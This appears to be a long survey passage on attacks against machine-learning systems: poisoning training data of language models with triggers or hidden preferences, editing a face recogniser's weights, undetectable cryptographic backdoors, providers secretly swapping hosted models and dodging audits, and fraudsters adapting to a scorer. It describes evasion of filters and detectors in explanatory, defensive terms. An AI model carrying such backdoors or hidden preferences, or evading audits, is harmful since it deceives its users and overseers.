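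A small, fixed number of documents was not enough for this attack. In single runs, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three sizes. With the rare trigger and 50,000 documents, the success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The number of documents was the same for all three models and their share of the training data fell as the models grew, so neither explains why the middle model had the highest rate. The differences may be mostly noise, since success rates in three runs of the largest model at the 0.1% level ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. We can infer that the number of documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour, but we can't infer much about how that number changes with scale.

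Graf and colleagues found that clean training can remove much of a different kind of poison. They biased models towards one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then trained them on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the attack survived best in the larger models.

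### A preference that filters could not remove

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also studied preferences, but their results conflict with those of Souly and colleagues on what determines an attack's success. They fine-tuned models on up to 52,000 pairs of everyday instructions and short answers. The answers carried a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, even though the researchers had filtered out overt references to the target. One typical answer was that an API is a software intermediary.

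Each trained model answered 50 variations of "Name your favourite ...", and the effect was measured by how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never did. The preference passed to models from several companies, including models unrelated to the one that wrote the training answers.

The researchers then tested ten defences that work on the data before training, plus a control that removed 10% of the records at random. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, under the control and two of the more demanding defences. In one, another language model removed suspicious records after receiving a full description of the attack. In the other, a language model reworded every answer.

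| Target | Random removal | Informed filter | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filters based on word frequencies or a language model's judgement caught less than 6% of the poisoned records and flagged clean ones at about the same rate. But both types caught every poisoned record in a conventional backdoor dataset, where an odd trigger word made the records easy to identify.

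Draganov and colleagues call the improvements from the best defences marginal, but that seems too pessimistic about rewording, which cut pro-Reagan answers from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison also eliminated that model's preference for Stalin, though the other three preferences remained at 34% to 56%. No defence worked reliably, and a real defender wouldn't have samples of the poison to train a classifier on.

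The simplest way to audit the models after training was to ask direct questions, some as general as what the model's favourite thing was, and have another model judge the replies. The judge flagged every evaluation of the models with a plain preference for Reagan, but also 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated auditor that questions a model over many turns, barely distinguished the Reagan models from the clean one. Another version showed a preference for Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questions did much worse on that version, because an auditor is unlikely to bring up Reagan by chance.

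A smaller experiment produced a result that conflicts with Souly and colleagues' finding. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both were 40% poisoned, so the effect tracked the percentage of poisoned records rather than their number. The comparison covered one target, one trained model and two dataset sizes, so it is much narrower evidence than the 72 models.

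### Count against percentage

The stage of training can't explain the conflict, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned records mattered more than their proportion in fine-tuning too. The conflict more likely arises because clean records contradict only some kinds of poison.

Consider a very simple learner that copies whatever it has seen most often for each kind of input. It trains on n poisoned records and m clean ones. If the poison relies on a trigger that never appears in clean data, then all the records with the trigger are poisoned:

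n ÷ (n + 0) = 100%.

If the poison affects only inputs with a trigger that clean records lack, the attacker needs just enough poisoned records for the learner to pick up the pattern, however many clean records there are. But if the poison is meant to change answers to ordinary questions, the clean records cover the same questions and counteract it. With n poisoned records and m clean ones on those questions, the poisoned share is n ÷ (n + m), which stays the same if both numbers double.

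Real networks are more complicated, but other results fit this account. In Graf and colleagues' study of company preferences, the larger models trained on more text, so at a fixed percentage they saw up to 20 times as many poisoned examples. The bias before the clean conversations still stayed roughly the same, as it should if the percentage governs broad preferences. This evidence is only suggestive because model size also changed. A better test would vary the count and percentage of poisoned examples separately for a hidden preference that appears only after a trigger.

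There is also a theoretical reason why triggers need so few poisoned records. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses how strong a trigger must be in a simplified network when a share π of the data is poisoned. As π falls, the required strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) if the network can't learn new features. If it can, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. The paper offers this feature learning as a mechanism for the near-constant count, although the poisoned share still matters a little in its model.

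The same reasoning applies to the fraud scorer. Suppose 100 undisputed frauds share a combination of merchant and amount that no other payment has. Every record of that combination is labelled "genuine", however many other payments are made that day. If another 900 frauds with the same combination are disputed, only 10% of its records are labelled "genuine", and the scorer will probably learn to flag it. An operator should therefore worry most about patterns that are rare in honest data.

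### Filtering the training text

If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, a filter's effectiveness depends on how many it lets through. In the gibberish experiment, removing 60% of the 250 documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. But an attacker could get 250 documents past a filter that catches a share r of the poison by sending 250 ÷ (1 − r), or 25,000 if the filter catches 99%. Having to send more documents may deter some attackers.

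Commonly used filters were built to find well-written text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. This small difference suggests that the filters rejected most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived, presumably because a faithful rewrite preserves the text's claims.

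Hu and colleagues expect their attack to be hard to filter out too, because the poisoned documents resemble ordinary technical writing. An attacker can also design records to pass detectors that look for outliers. Some training methods don't need to identify the poisoned records, because they guarantee that a limited number of them can't change a prediction.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set. The cost of a demonstration has fallen. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a Chinese-language report, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, in an hour for less than $100. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues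 (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and saved models can cause coding agents to run malicious code.

Warnings to businesses tend to leave out the conditions under which poisoning works. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, says that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. That is true when the attack makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 250 poisoned documents had no effect on the agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

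TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make those services useless by poisoning their models, and warns of collateral damage. The campaign's existence doesn't show that any of the activists' text has reached a training set or changed a model's answers.

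## Altered model files and models swapped by the provider

An attacker who can change the model directly doesn't need to influence its training data. Altered files and swapped models need different checks, because an operator who has the model file can inspect every weight, while a customer of a remote service sees only its answers.

### Editing one layer of a face recogniser

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir showed in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) that a targeted edit to a model can take little work. They attacked FaceNet, a neural network used to check whether two photographs show the same person. FaceNet turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, called a feature vector, and reports a match if the angle between the two vectors is below a threshold. Training groups the vectors for one person's photographs into a narrow cone and spreads different people's cones apart.

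To hide someone, the attacker averages the feature vectors of a few photographs of that person. This gives the direction at the centre of the cone, x, which the attacker scales to length 1. The attacker then replaces the network's last weight matrix, W, with

W′ = (I − xxᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix. The new matrix removes the part of every feature vector that points along x. For the hidden person, that is the part that all the photographs share. What remains varies from one photograph to the next and points in all directions.

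If two photographs of the target each lie 30° from the centre of the cone, in unrelated directions, the cosine of the angle between them is cos²30° = 0.75, so the angle is about 41°. The edit leaves only the unrelated parts, so the angle becomes 90°, as it would be for two strangers. Other people's vectors barely change, because a random vector in 512 dimensions has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along x.

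Zehavi and colleagues tested this attack on ten celebrities, one at a time. Depending on the celebrity, the edited network failed to match two photographs of that person 97.02% to 98.31% of the time. Its accuracy on a standard test of other people was 99.35% before the edit and 99.25% to 99.38% afterwards. When they edited one model to target all ten celebrities, accuracy fell only to 98.87%, and the attack still worked at least 96.39% of the time on each of them.

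A similar edit can make the network confuse two people by removing the direction that separates their cones. The edited network classified photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. On a test built from pairs of lookalikes, which requires a stricter threshold, this attack worked 67.52% or 77.48% of the time, depending on the network's training data.

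The attacker needs some photographs of the target and write access to the model file, but doesn't need training data or control over how the target looks on camera. Developers often adapt public models by retraining only the last layer, so an attacker could download a model, edit that layer, and upload the result as an improved version.

Zehavi and colleagues also found a way to detect the edit and a way to evade that detection. Removing a direction lowers the rank of the matrix, the number of independent directions in its output, from 512 to 511. Trained matrices almost always have full rank, so a lower rank is suspicious. But the last matrix in such networks has many more columns than rows, which lets the attacker add an unrelated direction that restores the rank and keeps the person hidden.

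An insider could alter a fraud scorer made of decision trees even more simply, by adding a branch that gives a low score to every payment to one merchant. If few frauds go through that merchant, the overall miss rate would barely change, as in the earlier evasion example, and validation on older payments would not reveal the edit. Comparing the file with a signed copy saved straight after training would reveal it, but a bank that buys its model from a supplier may never have had a clean copy.

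### Incidents on public model hubs

In 2023 Mithril Security, a French company, demonstrated this kind of attack on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. It edited the open language model GPT-J-6B to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under a name that differed by one letter from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark differed from the original's by about 0.1%.

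Most of the malicious uploads that security companies have reported instead contain code that can run on the computer that loads them. Python's pickle, a common file format for models, allows this because it can store instructions as well as numbers. In 2024 JFrog described about 100 such models on Hugging Face. In 2025 ReversingLabs found two more, which Hugging Face's own scanner had failed to flag. Their files were deliberately broken, but the harmful code ran before the loading program reached the broken part.

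Safer file formats that store only numbers prevent this. They do nothing against an edited weight matrix, which *is* only numbers.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are limits to what inspecting a model can detect. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it find a slight change to any application that will make the model approve it. The company could then sell these changes to applicants.

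They proved two separate results, which differ in what the bank can see and in which models they cover.

One result applies to any classifier, provided the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so their answers stay the same.

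Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help an outsider create new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption most of modern cryptography also depends on. However, someone reading the model's code might still notice the checker.

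The size of the input also matters. A fraudster who can choose any amount below €100, to the cent, has 10,000 options, or about 13 bits. Practical signatures take hundreds of bits, so a single payment amount can't hold a signature. The supplier could use a short code instead, but then the bank could test all 10,000 amounts. An image or a long free-text field would leave much more room.

The other result holds even if the bank sees all the weights and all the training data. It covers only certain simple networks, such as those using random Fourier features. Such a network computes

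f(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the input x with a random vector gᵢ. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest company runs the training correctly on the right data and interferes only with the random numbers. It picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, and

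cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt).

Every term changes sign, so the decision does too.

To anyone without k, the vectors gᵢ look like ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling them apart is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, a problem that underlies much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. They gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. That proof assumes it is hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

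These networks are much simpler than the ones companies now deploy, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Anyone who sees both an altered input and its original can also subtract one from the other to get k and reuse it, a weakness the signature version lacks.

Researchers have considered several ways to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. For example, a bank that hires a company to train its model could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training program. This would work when the company provides only computing power, but it is much harder when the bank is also paying for the company's expertise.

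Training the delivered model a little further can also fail to remove an alteration. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network, with one additional layer, so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training steps don't change it.

A third option is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This neutralises changes that are much smaller than the noise, but a supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. If the bank adds too much noise, the model becomes useless on honest applications.

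### What backdoor scanners can do

Most scanners look for signs of a trigger. Trigger inversion, used by tools such as Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO, searches for a pattern that changes the model's answer when added to its inputs. Spectral methods look for a group of records that leave an unusual trace in the network's internal calculations. Neither approach suits the face-recognition edit, which has no trigger and works on ordinary photographs. Spectral methods also can't find the backdoor in random Fourier features without solving the lattice problem.

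Defenders have better prospects against backdoors that an attacker plants through the labels of poisoned data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied the hidden rule that determines which inputs count as triggers. A defender wants to recover this rule because blocking triggers one by one fails if the attacker can keep producing new ones. Kaneko proved that if an attacker uses labels to plant a rule and the model learns it, a defender can learn it too.

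If an attacker can teach a model to recognise triggers by training it on labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same procedure to train a recogniser that is about as accurate. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails as well.

Results from experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule depended on one position in the input, and both stayed at chance level when the rule depended on a key that was hard to learn.

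The condition about examples is hard to meet, because a defender who has the model's weights may not have examples of triggers, and an attacker can make them rare. Kaneko found that examples produced by an existing trigger-inversion method were good enough for rules of moderate complexity, though more complex rules required more examples. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. A clean scan is therefore reasonable evidence against a simple trigger learned from data, but weak evidence against a deliberate edit by the supplier.

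### Testing a model on someone else's server

A company that runs a model for its customers may save money by switching to a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights need.

If a hosting company runs the fraud scorer and the bank keeps its own copy, the bank can easily check for a swapped model by sending test payments to the host and comparing the scores with its own. Suppose the host uses a cheaper model for a random 20% of payments, and that model's scores differ noticeably. The chance that 20 test payments all reach the right model, so that the bank misses the swap, is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

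If the right model misses 20% of frauds and the cheaper one misses 45%, the swap would raise the true miss rate to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 45% = 25%. The scorer would miss 50 more frauds a day, while the bank's tests of its own copy would still show a 20% miss rate.

Language models are harder to check because their output is usually partly random. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the randomness by setting two small models to always produce the most likely next token. Across 100 queries, the answers from commercial services still never exactly matched those from local copies, probably because of differences in software and graphics processor arithmetic. An auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers.

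Cai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the model the provider actually runs. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are equal for every prompt the auditor might send, and the alternative is that they differ for at least some. This is a two-sample test, like the one for comparing live payments with training payments.

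Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the approach for language-model services, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a function k(y, y′) that says how similar two answers are. Cai and colleagues count the positions at which the two answers have the same token. Then

MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are independent answers from the advertised model, q and q′ are independent answers from the provider, and E means the average. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and MMD² is zero.

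In a simple example, a prompt has a one-token answer, A or B. The advertised model answers A 80% of the time, and the substitute answers A 50% of the time. Two answers from the advertised model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability of agreement is 0.5 for two answers from the substitute, and also 0.5 for one answer from each model. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

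An estimate of MMD² from a limited number of answers will rarely be exactly zero, even for an honest provider. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance. The auditor pools all the answers, then randomly divides them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD², repeating the division and calculation perhaps 1,000 times. If the provider is honest, the real division should look like any of these random ones. If only 12 of 1,000 random divisions give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012, and an auditor using the usual 5% limit rejects the null hypothesis.

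Gao and colleagues found that the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across a range of altered models, with an average of only 10 answers per prompt. When they tested 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Cai and colleagues caution that reputable providers can fail such tests because they run the same model with different software.

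### Full replacements and compressed copies

Cai and colleagues compared several kinds of audit. Most can detect a completely different model, but they are poor at detecting compressed copies of the right one.

| Method | Different model | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the models' texts | About 98% accurate; about 80% for two sizes in one family | 48.7–51.7% accurate, the same as guessing |
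| Asking the model who made it | Often reveals the family, unless hidden instructions override it | Doesn't work |
| Benchmark scores | Reveal a large difference in ability | Usually within normal variation |
| MMD | Usually works | Poor for smaller models, better for larger ones |
| Token probabilities | Work if the auditor has a reference copy | Work best, if the provider reveals them |

The benchmark results show why compression is hard to detect. On a broad test of knowledge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 78.17% and its compressed 8-bit version scored 77.84%. The 8-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 62.76%. A customer would have a good chance of noticing if they received the smaller model, but not if they received the 8-bit version, which would also reduce the quality of their results much less.

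Token probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to possible next words, are more revealing because they respond to small changes in the weights. But many providers don't supply them, and the probabilities vary somewhat with hardware and software. An auditor also needs a copy of the model for comparison, which rules out proprietary models.

Newer audits have improved on these results. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that well-chosen prompts can expose a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model, and that detection gets easier as models get larger. The audit did not flag a difference between two separate runs of the same 16-bit model.

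Full replacement has also become very cheap to detect. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test a model by repeatedly asking it to make trivial choices, such as picking a number or a colour from a list. Models have stable and distinctive preferences in these choices, so the test compares the model's answers to each question with the official service's and combines the results into one p-value. With five questions and 250 requests, it detected most substitutions among 16 models, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models they priced. They warn that the right model can also fail the test if its instructions or settings have changed.

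### Swapping the model on some queries

A provider can make detection harder by sending only some queries to the substitute. If the share is α, the customer receives answers from the mixture

M = (1 − α)P + αQ.

The difference between the advertised distribution and the mixture is P − M = α(P − Q), so it shrinks in proportion to α. MMD² depends on the square of that difference:

MMD²(P, M) = α² × MMD²(P, Q).

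With α = 0.2, only 0.2² = 4% of the squared discrepancy remains. In the example with answers A and B, the mixture returns A 74% of the time, and MMD² falls from 0.18 to 0.0072.

For distributions this close, the random error in the estimate of MMD² falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers. The auditor therefore needs about 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 times as many answers to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio after the signal has shrunk to 4%. With α = 0.1, it would take about 100 times as many.

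Cai and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. When the provider used the substitute model for 20% of queries, the test rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

A large enough audit can still detect mixing. If 250 requests are enough to catch a full replacement, about 6,250 should catch a 20% mixture. At the prices Miao and colleagues report, that would cost between about 8 cents and $1.20. The bigger difficulty is that the provider can easily recognise thousands of requests to pick a colour.

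### A test that looks like ordinary use

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit that is harder for a provider to spot because it sends each prompt only once and takes the prompts from real conversations. The auditor needs a local copy of the advertised model, so the test works only for models with published weights.

For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the provider and 100 from the local copy, then scores each answer. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer with many unlikely tokens gets a high score.

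The auditor then works out where the provider's answer falls among the local ones. For prompt i, with m local answers,

rᵢ = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) ÷ m,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the provider's answer beats 37 of 100 local answers and ties with none, rᵢ = 0.37.

If the provider runs the right model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution. It is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the values of rᵢ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model will tend to produce too many values in some parts of that range. To measure the unevenness, the auditor sorts the n values from smallest, r₍₁₎, to largest, r₍ₙ₎, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

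ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

The fractions (2i − 1)/(2n) are where the values would lie if they were perfectly even, so a large ω² counts against the provider.

Zhu and colleagues limited this test and an MMD test to 100 answers each from the provider. They varied the share of substituted queries from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

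| Substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test did better on all three 4-bit copies, though only barely for Llama. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test was much better at finding hidden instructions that disabled a model's safety training, with scores of 0.858 to 0.895.

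The rank test was also less affected by formatting. One commercial service running Mistral left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. The MMD test, which compares characters by position, flagged the service in every trial. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's detection rate fell to 21%. The rank test flagged the service in 19% of trials even with the space missing.

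Swapping the model on only some queries also weakens this test. If a provider swaps it on 20% of queries, only 20% of the ranks come from the wrong distribution, so the ranks are less uneven than they would be after a full swap. The test's main advantage is that an auditor can send many more prompts without attracting attention. Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider who knows the method and uses the right model only for prompts that would expose the substitute.

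### When the provider recognises the audit

A provider who can recognise audit queries can send them to the advertised model and all others to the cheap one, instead of relying on mixing. The auditor then sees no discrepancy, however many queries it sends. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could do this by checking each incoming prompt against a list of known benchmark questions.

*AgentProv* (2026) describes a test that tells models apart by how they choose among software tools. It distinguished all 66 pairs of 12 models and never rejected a model compared with itself. The researchers then trained a substitute to imitate the right model on the test's questions, and it passed on those questions but failed on new ones. A provider could also pass by recognising the questions and replaying the right model's answers, but could not prepare this way for questions it had never seen.

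A published set of probes stops being useful once providers start looking for it, so an auditor needs a supply of new questions that resemble ordinary traffic. Hardware that certifies which model a server is running would make these questions unnecessary, but the provider has to agree to use it.

### The audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs". These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it, and do not document where their answers come from. The researchers searched the published code of papers from two major conferences for the services' addresses, then looked for other projects using the same addresses. They found 17 services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

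The researchers tested three of the services in detail between September and December 2025. Each offered eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of questions and compares the answers with a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but less closely than the official service did.

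The tool's error rate can't easily explain so many failures. In a trial with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, which would average less than one false flag in 24 cases. It also missed 5% of substitutions, while the MMD test missed 18.67%. However, that trial covered only six set-ups, and real services may run models that are missing from the database.

The 11 failures also differ in kind. Four matched an unrelated and much cheaper open model. For example, two services' versions of GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters. Another four matched a larger or newer model from the same company, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so cost-cutting probably doesn't explain them. The other three matched a different DeepSeek model from the one advertised, and two of those models lacked the reasoning mode the customer had asked for.

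Even the GPT-5 cases are uncertain. On a difficult mathematics competition, those two endpoints scored only 2.22 and 7.78 percentage points below the official service. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing GPT-5 with a 9-billion-parameter model should lower the score by much more. They suggest that a substitute can sometimes perform about as well on standard tests. It is at least as likely that the tool misidentified the substitute, or that the services sent only some queries to the substitute.

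The largest loss of accuracy occurred in the shadow versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although all three matched that model in the fingerprint test, one of them less closely than the official service did. On questions from US medical licensing exams, the official service scored 83.82%, while the shadow versions averaged 36.95%. On a legal test, the shadow versions scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official service.

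Zhang and colleagues therefore don't treat different behaviour alone as evidence that a model was substituted. A lower score shows that a service doesn't reproduce the official one, but not why. They use the term "deceptive model claim" only when a service is sold as one model but its fingerprint matches another, and even then they don't claim to know the operator's intent.

In the Gemini case, the researchers suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. That would still be bad for customers, but it isn't model substitution. Wrong settings, cut-off prompts, hidden changes to the user's text and unstable connections could also alter the answers without any swap, and some of these may be honest mistakes. The three services agreed with the official answers on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the medical questions. Such similar results could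 mean that they all bought access from the same supplier, but performance data alone can't show whether they did.

Services that charged more were not significantly more accurate. The detailed results cover only three of the 17 services, chosen partly for their popularity. Four of the 17 have since closed, so nobody can now test which models they were running.

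## Shifts in the data caused by an attacker who responds to the model

An attacker can make a payment scorer unreliable by changing their behaviour after the scorer goes live, because live payments then stop resembling the ones it learned from. The attacker does not need to tamper with the training data, the model file or the server.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for a payment's features and y for whether it is fraudulent. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits up in two ways:

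p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y).

*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), a study of malware detectors, distinguishes three ways in which the distribution of the data can change. Covariate shift is a change in p(x), as when shoppers spend more in December. Label shift is a change in p(y), as when frauds double in number but look the same as before. Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same features now mean something different. Security researchers can rarely separate the three using a finite sample, so they usually call them all concept drift.

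One attacker can cause all three shifts at once. Suppose a ring commits 100 of the day's 1,000 frauds, each a single payment of €900. The scorer catches 90% of these in time for the merchant to hold back the goods, so each attempt earns the ring 0.1 × €900 = €90 on average. The scorer catches only 20% of €300 frauds, because honest customers often spend that much. Three €300 payments on different cards therefore earn an average of 3 × 0.8 × €300 = €720, so the ring switches to those. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) opens with an example of the same tactic.

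Suppose that each day honest customers make 20,000 payments of about €300, other fraudsters make 20, and the ring adds 300. The ring raises the number of such payments by only 1.5%, and the total number of frauds from 1,000 to 1,200. But the chance that a €300 payment is fraudulent rises from 0.1% to 1.6%, and the scorer still uses the 0.1% figure.

If the scorer used to miss 200 of 1,000 frauds a day, including 10 of the ring's, it now misses 430 of 1,200, made up of 240 of the ring's payments and the same 190 others. The true miss rate has risen from 20% to 36%, and the ring's daily takings have risen from €9,000 to €72,000. Yesterday's test set contains none of the new payments, so it still gives a 20% miss rate and 90% detection of €900 frauds. Checking its labels would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

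### What sets adversarial drift apart

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, identify three features of adversarial drift: only the malicious records change, the change depends on the deployed model, and it is meant to make that model fail. The ring's move has all three. If the scorer had been weak on €900 payments and strong on €300 ones, the ring would have stayed at €900. Operators therefore have some influence over how attackers move, since their choice of model determines which changes are profitable.

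Real data seldom fit the description exactly, because honest behaviour changes too. For instance, developers of harmless apps adopt new operating-system functions. But malware seems to cause most of the problem. Alam and colleagues found that detectors' confidence fell more on malicious files than on harmless ones. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, cite an earlier study of Android malware in which harmless apps had very little effect on performance.

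Attackers usually probe a model before they evade it. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a simulated attack that begins with one record, submits variations at growing distances from it, and keeps those that the model accepts. The attack then blends the accepted records and adds small random changes. If a €280 payment at noon and a €320 payment at four o'clock were both accepted, a €300 payment at two o'clock probably will be too. Fraudsters can't probe this freely because they have too few cards.

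At worst, attackers copy legitimate records so closely that no model using the same features can tell the two apart. Sethi and Kantardzic call this data nullification, a term they take from earlier work. Retraining can't fix it, so the operator has to find new features, which may take long manual investigation. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that defenders should make preventing data nullification their priority, even if that makes evasion slightly easier. This trade-off can make sense because a bank, for example, can recover from an attack that it can still recognise afterwards.

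### Retraining and the attacker's next move

After the ring switches, investigators confirm fraud in the 60 payments a day that the scorer catches, so a few examples are immediately available for training the next model. The other 240 get correct labels only if cardholders dispute them.

Suppose that after several weeks the retrained scorer catches 90% of €300 frauds. The ring's next move depends on whether the operator kept the older frauds in the training data. The catch rates below are assumptions.

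| Frauds in the training data | €900 caught | €300 caught | Ring earns from one €900 payment | Ring earns from three €300 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 20% | €90 | €720 |
| Recent only | 30% | 90% | €630 | €90 |
| Both | 90% | 90% | €90 | €90 |

A scorer trained only on recent frauds detects the old pattern less reliably, so the ring goes back to €900 payments. The operator retrains again, and the cycle repeats. Training on both old and recent frauds ends that cycle but gives the ring a reason to look for a new pattern, such as nine payments of €100.

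The cost of cards limits how far the ring can adapt. If the scorer catches 10% of €100 frauds, nine attempts bring in €810 on average. At €40 a card, the ring keeps €450 after paying for nine cards. At €100 a card, it loses €90, and the two older patterns lose money as well. To stop the ring, the operator only has to catch enough fraud to make the ring's best remaining option unprofitable.

### Planning for the response

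An operator who knows the attacker's costs could predict the attacker's next move. Dalvi and colleagues did this for spam. Finding an equilibrium of the full game, in which neither side would gain by changing strategy, was too complex. Instead, they started with the best filter for untampered messages, worked out the spammer's best reply to it, and then found the best filter against that reply. This calculation requires each side to know the other's costs and payoffs, which Naveiro and colleagues consider unrealistic in security.

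Naveiro and colleagues instead have the defender specify a range of plausible gains, costs and beliefs for the attacker. The defender then simulates many attackers drawn from these ranges and finds the best attack for each. The share that choose a particular change is the estimated probability of that change. When a record x′ arrives, the defender adds up every malicious record that could have become x′, weighted by those probabilities, and compares the total with the number of honest records that look the same.

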